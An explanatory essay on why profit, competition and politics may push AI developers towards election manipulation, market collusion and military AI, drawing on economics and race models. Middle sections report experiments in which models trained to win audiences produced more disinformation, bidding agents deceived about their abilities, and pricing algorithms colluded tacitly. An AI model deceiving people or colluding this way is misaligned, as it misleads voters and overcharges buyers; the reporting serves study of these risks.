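# Commercial and political incentives to build AI for election manipulation, market subversion and war

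## What would it mean for profit to push developers towards dangerous AI?

AI developers are companies that train AI models, the systems behind chatbots, pricing tools and some military software. Deployers, such as banks, campaigns and armies, put those models to particular uses. Most sales between the two benefit both and harm nobody else. Some harm third parties, such as voters who read a fabricated story, and the price leaves out that harm because it reflects only what the sale is worth to the buyer and what it costs the seller. Developers might therefore earn money or political favour from systems that harm other people. The worry is most concrete when AI is used to manipulate elections, subvert markets or fight wars.

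### Where the three uses begin and end

Election manipulation means changing an election's result by deceiving or covertly influencing voters, obstructing voting, or tampering with the count. This includes software that alters vote totals, but not a party using a chatbot to draft slogans that it prints under its own name. A party's openly labelled chatbot is harder to classify if it talks to each voter, works out which arguments move that person and leaves out whatever would not help the party. Human canvassers do much the same, and everything the chatbot says may be true, but if it leaves out enough, the voter can still end up with a false picture.

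European law draws the line in a different place. The EU's AI Act requires a risk assessment before high-risk systems can go on the market, and these include systems "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election". The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a page of worked examples, classes persuasion chatbots and the targeting of political adverts as high-risk, but not slogan drafting, campaign logistics or ballot scanning. The classification depends on intent and direct contact with voters, not on honesty. A truthful party chatbot is therefore high-risk, while a tool that drafts false slogans for staff to publish would seem not to be. General-purpose chatbots are hard for the law to classify too. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* interprets the draft guidelines as covering a general chatbot that lacks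 a safeguard against answering election questions, but criticises the drafting for obscuring this. The rules start to apply in December 2027.

Market subversion means profiting by defeating the process that makes a market useful, through collusion, price manipulation or deception of buyers. A supermarket that makes more money by forecasting demand for ice cream better than its rivals doesn't subvert the market, but two supermarkets whose managers agree to keep ice cream prices high do. Prices can also stay high without an agreement if each shop uses a program that adjusts prices to raise profit. If each program keeps its price high because the other reacts to cuts, shoppers pay a supracompetitive price, meaning one above what competition between the same sellers would produce. They lose as much as they would under a cartel, even though nobody has conspired. Economists call this tacit collusion.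 *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), a paper on AI agents in online marketplaces, cites as a classical result that even simple pricing algorithms learn to collude from payoffs alone.

Among military uses of AI, logistics software that predicts which trucks need new brakes is an easy case. An autonomous weapon is a very different case: once switched on, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense uses nearly those words in its Directive 3000.09, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which adds that international forums have no agreed definition. The US definition depends on the operator's role rather than the hardware, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out, so a cheap drone can be autonomous while an advanced jet is not. The hard case is targeting software that ranks hundreds of buildings for an officer who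 approves each in a few seconds, because the officer has formally intervened but may not have exercised any judgement.

Governments have not settled this either. A US presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warned that people routinely confuse categories of weapon. UN talks in November 2026 ended with a weak agreement that left open whether any future rules would be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) both attributed the outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia.

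People arguing about military AI use the word "dangerous" in several senses. Sometimes they mean that the weapon may misfire or escalate a conflict. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), for example, warns of a "flash war" between automated defences, similar to the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms reacting to one another wiped out a trillion dollars of share value in minutes. Sometimes they mean that the user is dangerous, as when an army that shells cities has accurate, well-supervised missile guidance. And sometimes they mean that the weapon lacks human control, whoever owns it and however well it works.

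People disagree most about which users are dangerous. An engineer may think she has a duty to supply her own country's forces, while a colleague sees those forces as the threat. The colleague would then be suspicious even of the brake-forecasting software. So whether profit draws firms into dangerous military work can depend on what "dangerous" means.

### The bakery

An externality is a cost or benefit of a transaction that falls on people who are not party to it. James D. Miller, a Smith College economist who wrote a microeconomics textbook (MIRI, 2013), explains the idea with the example of a bakery, which he then changes so that the bakery does more and more harm.

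At first the bakery is only noisy. Shoppers won't fix this, because a bakery that spends nothing on soundproofing can sell cheaper bread, and buying one loaf more or less doesn't change the noise. But the neighbours are few enough to bargain with the owner. The owner can offer them money or free bread, or a light sleeper can move out and a heavy sleeper can move in.

Suppose the bakery instead fills the whole city with smoke. The owner cannot negotiate with every resident, and the residents cannot all leave. Regulation still works because one government has authority over both the bakery and the people breathing its smoke, and inspectors can measure the air. Miller takes the mostly clean air of rich cities as evidence that even imperfect governments can control this kind of pollution.

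If the smoke spreads around the world, no such government exists. States have to agree with one another, even with their enemies, and each would rather the others paid. The problem is harder still if the harm is delayed. A homeowner whose roof will fail in ten years has reason to mend it now, even if he plans to sell this year, because a buyer will pay more for a sound roof. A politician who imposes a cost today for a benefit in twenty years has no similar way to gain from that benefit now. Finally, if people disagree about whether or when the smoke does harm, and the officials in charge don't understand the chemistry, those officials have to win an argument about the facts before they can discuss who pays.

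Miller places the risk of extinction from superintelligent AI at this far end. The three uses fall at different points on the range. Overcharging shoppers is closest to city smoke, because the loss is financial and a national regulator can often reach the seller. Election manipulation can cross borders, and its damage is nearly always disputed because nobody can rerun the vote without it. Harm from military AI often falls on foreigners, who cannot vote in the country whose government could restrain the supplier, and that government may also be the supplier's customer.

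The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that firms have less reason to invest in safety where harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Faivre and Cen (2026) write in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that those who cause AI's social harms generally do not suffer them.

### A bad contract that both sides want

Harm to outsiders matters little to the people signing a deal, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a political consultancy values a system for deceiving voters at $13 million. A developer can build and run it for $6 million and charges $10 million, so the developer makes $4 million and the consultancy gains $3 million. The public suffers $40 million of damage, or $2 for each of 20 million people.

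The two firms sign the deal because together they gain $7 million, even though everyone else loses $40 million and society is $33 million worse off. If *b* is the benefit to the customer, *c* the developer's cost and *h* the harm to outsiders, the deal is worth signing for the two firms whenever *b* is greater than *c*, however large *h* is. It does net damage whenever *h* is greater than *b* − *c*.

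The public won't buy the two firms off, as the neighbours might with the noisy bakery, even though anything over $7 million, or about 35 cents a head, would be enough. Nobody organises 20 million people over 35 cents, each of them would prefer the others to pay, and most will never hear of the contract.

A court might do better. If the developer faced a 10% chance of having to pay the full $40 million, its expected bill would be $4 million, which would wipe out its profit. But the consultancy could pay the developer up to $3 million more, so the chance would have to exceed 17.5% to prevent the deal. A tax of more than $7 million would also prevent it. Faivre and Cen favour taxes partly for this corrective effect, but concede that many AI harms are hard to measure.

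Investors' caution does not help by itself. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) values an AI investment as its expected return minus a penalty for uncertainty, which is the standard deviation of returns multiplied by a coefficient for the investor's dislike of risk. If the developer's $4 million profit has a standard deviation of $2 million and the coefficient is 0.5, the project is worth $3 million to the investor. That value still leaves out the $40 million because, as the paper notes, expected return excludes externalities unless somebody deliberately includes them.

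(An externality does not prove that a deal should be stopped. With harm of $5 million, the same contract would hurt the public and still create more than it destroyed. Few people would accept that arithmetic for a stolen election, but for ordinary commercial nuisances it is how economists reason.)

### Three routes from incentive to harm

The consultancy wanted the harm, and the developer sold it. Selling a harmful use directly is the simplest route, and in principle the easiest to stop, since the developer can find out what the customer wants and refuse. (A rival may then take the work, which is where competition enters.)

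A developer can also cause harm by spending too little on safeguards, even if none of its customers want to hurt anyone. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines when this happens, using a mathematical model of one AI provider selling to several competing firms. The provider first decides how much to spend on making its AI safe. Each firm then negotiates its fee, chooses its own safety spending, and competes for consumers. More safety training reduces accidents, with diminishing returns. Competition generally leads the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may spend less than would maximise that profit, because its safety work benefits every firm but it recovers only part of the benefit through fees.

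The result is mildly encouraging about toxic or incompetent chatbots, but Tsoy limits it to such lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophes. It also depends on accidents harming the business customers' reputation or bringing them penalties. If the victim is a voter who never learns which model wrote the lie, those customers could lose almost nothing, which would leave little reason to spend on safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly finds little evidence that AI firms take too little care over frequent, minor accidents, but more cause for concern about safety research, which is expensive up front and benefits competitors. An anonymous contributor to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, describes the extreme case, in which developers stand to make trillions of dollars in profit and a catastrophe would leave nobody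 to hold them liable.

The remaining route is to train a system to win and get harm as a by-product. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tried this with two small open models, Qwen and Llama. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Another AI model simulated twenty people who chose between pairs of texts, and the researchers retrained Qwen and Llama on the winning texts. In a variant, the two models also learned to predict the audience's thoughts. A separate model then checked the texts for deception and other harms.

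After training with the variant, Llama's campaign statements beat those of its untrained version in about 55% of contests, and the share containing disinformation rose from 5.1% to 6.4%. Qwen's social media posts beat those of its untrained version in about 57.5% of contests, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Nobody had rewarded the models for lying, and they had instructions to stay truthful.

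The effect is real but uneven. After training, Llama's social media posts became more popular and less false, with disinformation falling from 7.8% to 5.5%. The best-known figures, in the paper's abstract, also need care, because for sales and elections they pair the gain from one training run with the deception from another. El and Zou checked one result on people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. This confirms that the descriptions sold better but does not show that the falsehoods were the reason.

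Other experiments suggest the same without any retraining. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), AI agents bidding for contracts mostly used deception even when nobody had mentioned it, and explicit permission to deceive led to more deception but not more wins. Once such agents can rewrite their own instructions, however, they come to misrepresent their abilities and win more contracts by doing so, according to the summary in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026). In that paper's own simulated market, one group of agents drifted towards shorter and less accurate answers, although the experimenters had never told them how payment worked.

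### Political incentives, and what might hold developers back

Profit here means money from customers, but developers also have political incentives. A government can offer or withdraw both contracts, which bring ordinary revenue, and lenient regulation. A developer might therefore accept a thin margin on military work to stay in favour, or help a candidate for free because that candidate promises lighter rules. Its owners may also simply want the candidate to win. So a firm may have had an incentive to take a contract even if the contract looks unprofitable. Political incentives also weaken the remedy that worked for city smoke, because the officials who should put a price on the harm may themselves benefit from it.

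Market institutions, the private checks on a firm, counter these pressures. Customers can leave, and employees can quit or protest. Investors can sell their shares or press managers to change course. Insurers can charge more for risky work or decline to cover it, contracts can forbid particular uses, and victims can sue. Firms can also agree among themselves to hold back, though competition law may forbid such agreements. Miller would permit them. In the invented example, these checks together have to reduce the value of the deal by more than $7 million.

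Moreira Tomei and colleagues think such mechanisms can be powerful, though they do not claim that markets alone can protect the public. They cite owners of commercial property who replaced their roofs when insurance premiums rose. The analogy holds where whoever pays the premium can also reduce the risk, and where the insurer bears the loss. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) expresses less confidence that insurers, investors and business customers will press hard enough on AI developers, some of which sell very little to businesses. Some customers, such as the consultancy in the example, also do not want restraint and will not boycott a developer for building what they ordered.

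## How can competition lead a firm to build what harms everyone?

If the developer turns down the political consultancy, the consultancy still values a system for deceiving voters at $13 million, so it asks another developer. If that developer agrees, 20 million people read much the same lies, and the refusal has only moved the profit to another firm. According to the replaceability argument, refusing harmful work therefore changes nothing, because someone else will do it.

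People in other trades also argue that if they don't do something harmful, someone else will. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) gives the example of Boris Johnson, who opposed a motion to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia when he was a British minister in 2016. He told Parliament that other Western countries would rapidly fill the space. The paper also quotes Andrew Fastow, who as finance chief of Enron helped hide the losses that bankrupted it. Fastow said that if he had objected, the company would have found another finance chief, "but that doesn't excuse it". In the debate about AI, according to the forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the argument is "if we don't build it, then they will".

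### What has to be true for refusal to change nothing

A firm's refusal to build a harmful system makes no difference only if a rival actually takes the job and does it as well, as soon, and with the same restraint.

Whether a rival takes the job depends partly on cost. If the next-best developer would need $14 million to build the system, the consultancy won't pay, so the first developer's refusal prevents it from being built. Even when a rival would probably accept, refusing prevents some harm on average. If the chance is 90%, refusing prevents a tenth of the $40 million of harm, or $4 million, which equals the profit the developer gives up. If the chance is 80%, it prevents $8 million of harm, twice that profit. So a developer who cared as much about the voters' losses as about its own would need to be more than 90% sure that a rival would replace it before that could justify taking the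 job.

The rival's decision may also depend on the developer's. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. If so, a developer that races because its rivals will "do it anyway" makes them more likely to do it. With a single contract, refusing could instead make a rival more likely to build, because the remaining sellers would have one fewer competitor and get a better price.

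A rival may also do the work less well. If its weaker model writes lies that fewer voters believe, and the damage comes to $25 million instead of $40 million, the first firm's refusal has saved the public $15 million even though the campaign went ahead. The saving depends on how far the best developer is ahead of the next, and it is close to zero where several firms sell nearly identical models.

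Delaying an AI tool matters most when the tool is meant for an election, because elections have fixed dates. If the vote is six weeks away, a two-month delay keeps the tool from being used in it. The same delay to pricing software only spares shoppers two months of overcharging. Delaying a weapon may give governments time to agree on rules, or it may leave an army without something it needs in the middle of a war.

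Refusing to sell can make the world better or worse, depending on whether the seller that steps in is more or less careful. Johnson relied on the second possibility when he said the other countries would sell with fewer scruples. Falk and colleagues suspect that claims of this kind are often "mere excuses rather than sound justifications". One way to tell is to ask what the careful seller will do differently. A developer can point to a difference if it forbids certain uses and can see whether the customer obeys, but not if it would hand over the same system on the same terms as its rival.

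### The mice

Believing the argument also changes how people behave. Falk and colleagues tested this in Bonn with 252 people, mainly students. They gave 124 of them a choice between taking €10 and having a healthy mouse gassed, or taking nothing and letting it live for about two years. The mice were surplus laboratory stock that would all have died otherwise, but the participants learned this only afterwards. Of the 124, 46.0% took the money.

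The other 128 people decided in groups of eight, and each group had eight mice. Each person could take €10 whatever the others did, but if even one person took the money, all eight mice died. Nobody knew what the others were choosing. This time 58.6% took the money, and all the mice died.

A short calculation shows the reasoning behind the difference. Suppose a participant minds the deaths *c* times as much as losing €10, and thinks there is a chance *p* that the other seven will all refuse. Refusing saves the mice only if the others refuse too, so on average it is worth *p* × *c* times €10 to the participant. A person who thinks only about consequences takes the money whenever *p* × *c* is at most 1. Such a person who minds the deaths as much as losing €40 would refuse if the decision were theirs alone, but takes the money once *p* falls below 25%. Each person who gives in for this reason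 lowers *p* for everyone else, which tempts people who mind the deaths even more.

Participants who thought they were more likely to be decisive took the money less often, which fits this account. The researchers used participants' choices and beliefs to estimate that only 8.9% would have killed eight mice for €10 if they had been deciding alone, and that the average participant minded the deaths about as much as losing €71. Both estimates depend on an assumed distribution of moral feeling, so they are rougher than the observed percentages.

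A gap of 12.6 points in one experiment of this size could be partly luck, but a second experiment found a larger gap. People chose between €10 for themselves and €15 for a charity that helps children with cancer. Among people deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice destroyed the whole €120 donation, 58.3% did. When everyone chose a second time, the share keeping the money barely changed among people deciding alone but rose by another 12.5 points in groups. In a version where the eight chose in turn and could see earlier choices, 72.1% kept the money. Once one person had destroyed the donation, nearly everyone after them took the €10, and only two of the 30 groups gave the charity anything.

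The participants were right that they were replaceable, and if anything they overestimated their influence. In the charity groups, the chance of being decisive was about 0.2%, far below what most people guessed. Everyone who acts on the argument from replaceability is someone else's replacement, so the argument can be correct for each person and still ruin the outcome for all of them.

But the experimenters built most of the argument's premises into the rules. Anyone who refused was perfectly and immediately replaced, and a second person taking the money killed no extra mice. AI developers are rarely in that position. If one campaign buys a deceptive system and a rival campaign buys another, voters get two sets of lies, so the second seller has added to the harm. The experiment does fit a single contract well, because the customer needs only one willing seller. About 18% of the people who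 were certain that refusing was pointless refused anyway, but such a customer can ignore refusals like theirs.

### When a rival's shortcut lowers the price

Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, explains how competition can leave a firm unable to refuse harmful work and stay in business, even if its owners want to behave well. He treats good conduct as something owners buy, like a nicer office, and buy less of when their income falls. If a competitor saves money by behaving badly, it can lower its prices. Honest firms then have to lower theirs, which leaves their owners with less to spend on good conduct.

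In the consultancy example, suppose the developer spends $1 million of its $4 million profit on a team that checks what customers do with its models. A rival with no such team offers the same work for $8 million instead of $10 million. If the developer matches that price, its profit halves, and the team takes up half of it instead of a quarter. The developer now has more reason to cut the team, even though it is no greedier than before. People call this a race to the bottom, in which each firm lowers its standards because it would otherwise lose to rivals that do.

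In one of Shleifer's examples, an importer pays a customs official a bribe smaller than the tariff. He can then undercut the honest importers, who must bribe too or close. Neither he nor the official will report the other, because both gain. The consultancy and its developer would have the same reason to keep quiet. Another example is the technology companies of the dot-com years, some of which issued shares to pay their running costs. A company that reported its earnings honestly while others inflated theirs would have paid more for capital and might not have survived. An AI developer that needs new money from investors every year could face similar pressure to take work it dislikes.

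Shleifer argues that persuasion works best where competition is weak. Protesters can persuade Nike to use adult workers because its brand earns enough to pay them, but they have little influence over a subcontractor with no profit to spare. He also doubts that consumers will reward good firms soon enough, or that regulators with weak powers can resist a practice that cuts costs. He is still optimistic about the long run, because competition makes societies richer and richer societies pay more for ethical behaviour.

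Shleifer argues from examples and does not test the idea. Some evidence from real firms comes from garages that test cars' exhaust fumes, where the driver wants to pass and other people breathe the fumes. According to The Dish's *Competition And Corruption* (2012), researchers found that cheating appears to rise with the threat of losing customers to rivals. The consultancy's case is similar, since the customer wants the misconduct and may go elsewhere to get it.

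Experiments on individuals find a much smaller effect. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) had 45 research teams each design a test of whether competition makes people behave worse, then randomly assigned 18,123 people among the tests. On average, competition made behaviour worse by 0.085 standard deviations. At that size, a random person who had competed would behave worse than a random person who had not about 52 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference. Results varied across the designs far more than chance would explain. Four designs gave strong evidence that competition worsened behaviour, one gave strong evidence that it improved it, and the half that other teams had rated most highly showed no clear effect.

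That is a good reason not to rely heavily on any single experiment, including the mouse experiment. It is weaker evidence against Shleifer's argument, because participants in an online study don't go bankrupt. Competition might decide which firms survive even if it hardly changes anyone's morals.

### Models trained to win

Competition can also produce deception that no manager chose. When El and Zou trained Qwen and Llama on the texts that a simulated audience preferred, some kinds of falsehood became more common. The paper's headline figures are relative changes, which give a very different impression from the rates themselves. The table shows the share of texts that a checking model flagged before and after training, for the variant in which the models also learned to predict the audience's thoughts.

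| Flagged as | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% → 1.27% (+40%) | 2.28% → 2.60% (+14%) |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% → 7.23% (+27%) | 5.08% → 6.41% (+26%) |
| Populist language in campaign statements | 26.69% → 29.87% (+12%) | 23.02% → 24.97% (+8%) |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% → 4.79% (+189%) | 7.78% → 5.53% (−29%) |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | 1.60% → 1.86% (+16%) | 0.98% → 1.37% (+40%) |

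Llama's 14% rise in misrepresentation comes to about three more pitches in 1,024, and it may not be real. The researchers ran the check three times on each version of the model, and two of the three runs gave 2.54% both before and after training. The evidence for a rise in Qwen's social media disinformation is much stronger. The count went from about 17 posts to 49, with little variation between runs.

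To detect disinformation, the checking model looked only for numbers that were not in the source text. That catches the post that raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80, but it would also flag a true figure missing from the source and overlook any lie without a number. The populism check looked for phrases such as "take back", which many honest politicians use.

The simulated audience included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by facts such as age, education and income. Training again made the texts more persuasive. Misrepresentation in sales and populist language rose again, by 18% and 19% on average, but election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by about 6%. So the disinformation result, which matters most for elections, depends on which simulated voters the models are trained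 to persuade. Real voters might be harder to fool than either group, because they have other sources of information and can punish a candidate for making things up.

The test on real people drew its 925 choices from only 38 participants, but the analysis treated every choice as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Deception also didn't always increase sales. The checking model flagged Qwen's sales pitches for misrepresentation a little more often after training, but the pitches sold hardly any better.

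When the study's researchers tried to train an OpenAI model on the election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job as unsafe, though it accepted the sales and social media tasks. The refusal did not prevent election training, because anyone can download Qwen or Llama instead and train it on whatever they like.

### The investor who ignores the end of the world

The deals described so far could harm voters and shoppers, who are outsiders to them. But a firm's investors might also fund a product even though it could ruin them. *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business* (Miller, 2012) describes how this could happen. In its model, a firm trying to build AGI may lose its investors' money, make them rich, or destroy the value of money, either by ending scarcity or by wiping out humanity.

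Suppose a firm has a 10% chance of riches and a 90% chance of ordinary failure. Investors may well put their money elsewhere. The firm then switches to a more reckless plan, with the same 10% chance of riches, a 30% chance of ordinary failure and a 60% chance of a catastrophe that makes money worthless. A purely financial investor can disregard the catastrophe because it would make every other investment worthless too. In the remaining 40% of cases, the shares pay off one time in four instead of one time in ten, so replacing ordinary failures with catastrophes has made the firm a better investment.

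In MIRI's *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*, Miller compares this to betting everything you own that an asteroid will miss the earth. His interviewer, Luke Muehlhauser, objects that investors can't stop an asteroid but can decline to fund a dangerous company. Miller answers with the example of a mine that probably contains mithril, a precious metal from Tolkien's novels, but where digging may wake a Balrog, a monster that would destroy civilisation. The mine's promoter tells a worried investor that her share is too small to matter and that other people will put up the money, including some who don't believe in Balrogs. He adds that if this company fails, another will dig, and if no company does, some army will want the mithril. He concludes that she will face the same danger whether or not she invests, so she might as well have some of the profit.

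This is the replaceability argument again, with the same weaknesses. A very large investor's share is big enough to matter, and delaying the dig is worth something if people might learn how to deal with Balrogs. Whether a share is "too small to matter" also depends on whose losses count. If one investor's money raised the chance of human extinction by one in a billion, that would be about eight deaths on average. Most people would care about those deaths, but an investor interested only in her own returns would ignore them. Miller says explicitly that he is describing the self-interested investor.

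Robin Hanson, an economist who published a comment alongside the chapter, accepted its logic but called the assumptions "quite extreme, and quite unlikely". Miller imagines one public company that builds the whole system and changes the world overnight. Hanson expected an industry in which each firm competes with several others to make one small part, and each innovation adds only a little. No single company's shares would then depend on the end of money, and everyone else would have time to react. He also thought ambitious projects were more likely in private companies, most of which are run by a controlling shareholder. Such an owner would probably think about scenarios a stock price leaves out.

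Miller conceded that his analysis is useless to anyone who thinks a sudden leap in machine intelligence is very unlikely, and that past technologies support Hanson's view. But he thought such a leap had a significant chance of happening.

Hanson's picture weakens the point about share prices, but it does little to answer the point about the mine. It may even strengthen the promoter's case, because a firm that makes one small, replaceable part has even more reason to think its refusal pointless. The controlling owner is also less reassuring than he sounds, because he may care a great deal about staying alive and still conclude that his rivals will dig.

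### Racing for a prize that isn't worth winning

The AI industry has ended up somewhere between the two pictures, with a small number of firms each training whole models. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model a race between such firms. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI brings disaster. In the model, when the industry's resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of disaster when AGI arrives goes up.

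Their most striking result is that once the number of firms passes a critical level, firms keep racing to reach AGI even though winning has negative expected value. With fewer firms, reaching AGI is worthwhile for the winner.

Invented numbers show how this can be rational. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to the winner, and a disaster loses every firm 300, whoever causes it. Suppose also that the chance of disaster is 20% with two firms and 30% with five. The winner's expected payoff is then 80 − 60 = 20 with two firms, but 70 − 90 = −20 with five, so in the five-firm case everybody would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out while the others continue still faces the 30% chance of disaster and has no chance of the prize, so its expected payoff is −90. As Dziuda says in a UChicago Harris article (2026), the firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

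*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that a worse disaster doesn't deter firms from racing, in a different model where nearly all the gains go to the winner. In the invented example, if the disaster costs 600 instead of 300, winning is worth −110 and losing −180, but the difference is still 70 because the disaster hurts a firm equally whether it wins or loses. Winning now stops being worthwhile at a risk of about 14% instead of 25%, so there are more situations in which firms race towards something they would rather nobody had. The paper calls these situations the "suicide region".

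This depends on each firm taking the others' racing as given. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at its own steady rate, and its results are less gloomy. When the firms are level and their technology is only a little ahead of what is safe, they both pause, but when it is far ahead, they both race, presumably because safety would take too long to catch up. The racing outcome remains even when safety research advances almost as quickly as the technology can. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a similar model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which firms find it harder to hold a steady pace if they can hide what their systems can do.

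In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, several policies help, but only in some circumstances. Mergers help by reducing the number of racers. A firm's credible commitment to go slower also helps, because its competitors should slow down in response, and all of them may end up better off. A cautious public project can have a similar effect. Limiting the firms' computing power or money always delays AGI, but when there are few firms it can also make AGI less safe, because they would have spent some of those resources on safety. When there are too many firms, the same limits make AGI safer. UChicago Harris adds that a company that lobbies for regulation while spending billions on the race is not necessarily hypocritical, because only a rule that also binds its rivals would let it slow down.

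### Launching too soon, and waiting too long

A more common decision in the industry than whether to build AGI is whether to release a product now or test it for longer. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms that face this choice over two periods. In their model, releasing a product reveals whether it is safe, and a firm can withdraw one that isn't. Private testing also provides evidence about safety, but it may not settle the question. The firm that launches first keeps more of the market.

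Suppose that a safe product earns $100 million a year across the whole market, that an unsafe one costs its makers $400 million in liability, and that the chance of its being unsafe is 25%. Both firms use the same underlying technology, so either both products are safe or neither is. A year of testing would find any flaw. A firm that launches a year before its rival keeps 90% of the market afterwards. One firm's expected profit over two years, in millions of dollars, is then:

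| | Rival tests first | Rival launches now |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests first | 37.5 | 7.5 |
| Firm launches now | 42.5 | 25 |

Each firm earns more by launching now, whatever its rival does. So both launch and make $25 million each, when they could have made $37.5 million each if both had tested first, and the public runs a 25% risk of a disaster that testing would have prevented. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best individual choice leaves both worse off. In other versions of the model, a firm would wait if it were sure its rival would too, and launches only because it fears missing out.

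Choi and colleagues also find that firms may launch later than would be best for their combined profits. This can happen when private testing reveals little and the two products are very similar. The best way for each firm to learn whether its own product is safe is then to watch what happens to its rival's, so each would like the other to go first. As the chance of the product being unsafe rises, the firms in the model go from launching too soon to waiting too long. At still higher risk, neither would launch in the first period even if the two coordinated.

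"Too long" here means too long for the two firms. If the possible harm to society is large, the public will usually be better off if they wait. The result means that competition can make firms either more or less cautious. A rush is most likely where being first is very valuable and everyone has built on the same technology.

### Elections, markets and wars are different races

The pressure to skimp on testing should apply to almost any AI product, including those discussed here. A developer selling a campaign tool six weeks before a vote has little time to test it, and the customer will have no use for it after the vote. But the AGI models' assumption that disaster strikes the firm that causes it applies least well to these products.

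In those models the firms fear what they are building, so they would be careful if there were few of them, and each would welcome a credible promise to slow down. The developer of a system for deceiving voters has no such fear, because other people bear the $40 million of harm. It would sign the contract whether it had ten rivals or none. Without rivals, it could no longer use competition as an excuse, and by Shleifer's reasoning it would be richer and better able to act ethically, but it would still make $4 million by signing.

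In elections, the race is between the customers. Each candidate may buy a deceptive system for fear that their opponent will. If both do, the advantages roughly cancel out, both sides lie to voters, and the developers make two sales. Withdrawing the product after it has done its damage, which Choi and colleagues assume is possible, would not undo the election result.

In markets, the race to the bottom helps explain why sellers deceive buyers, but not why they collude, since collusion happens when sellers stop competing. A shop that describes its goods honestly may lose sales to one that doesn't. Mergers make the AGI race safer in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, but they would also make high prices easier to sustain.

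War fits the models most closely. Rival armies may each want faster weapons while both fear an accidental war, and they share that danger in much the way the models assume. The promoter of the mine was also most convincing when he said that some army would want the mithril. But the models fit the danger of escalation, not every danger of military AI. For example, an accurate missile that an army fires at foreign civilians poses little threat to the company that built its guidance system.

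Miller's investors could disregard the end of the world, but they couldn't disregard the bad outcomes of these three uses, short of a war that destroyed everything. After a price-fixing scandal, for example, money still has value and the courts are still open, so shareholders can lose money. Election manipulation is a harder case because the winner may appoint the prosecutors, so a firm that helped the winner might escape punishment.

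## Who pays for AI that manipulates elections?

In the invented example, the political consultancy paid its developer $10 million. Real buyers often pay AI developers far less. Shortly before New Hampshire's primary in January 2024, voters received phone calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them to save their votes for November. *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, notes that the fake audio reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant who commissioned the calls, $6 million, but a New Hampshire jury later acquitted him of criminal charges.

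A developer that had refused Kramer would have lost about a dollar. A developer can therefore have almost nothing to gain from a sale even when the buyer has a strong motive to deceive voters. Most of the money in election manipulation goes to other firms.

### Campaigns

American campaigns now spend heavily on adverts made with AI. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, puts the total for the midterm elections at $137 million by 11 October in *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that the money paid for 220 videos, and that the group found less than $50,000 of such spending in the 2024 campaigns. The group's two earlier counts, in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* and *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), show how fast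 the total grew.

| Count published in 2026 | Adverts found | Spending | From the Republican side | Disclosed the use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | about $20 million | 70% | 48% |
| September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 31% |
| October | 220 | over $137 million | 81% | under 30% |

The researchers found these adverts by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and looking for AI visuals in the adverts they tracked. They call their count an undercount, since nobody can always tell whether a video used AI. Searching for disclaimers also makes adverts that disclosed AI easier to find, so the true share that did so may be even lower.

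The $137 million is an estimate of what sponsors spent on running the adverts, about $620,000 per advert on average. Most of that goes to television stations and online platforms rather than to AI companies. It is a small part of spending on American political advertising. Senate candidates of the two main parties benefited from $463 million of advertising in the two weeks to 11 October alone.

Campaigns want AI because it saves money. Republicans told Axios that AI adverts are cheaper and easier to make than traditional ones (*GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, 2026). Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that Republicans use AI adverts more than Democrats do because their party views the technology more favourably.

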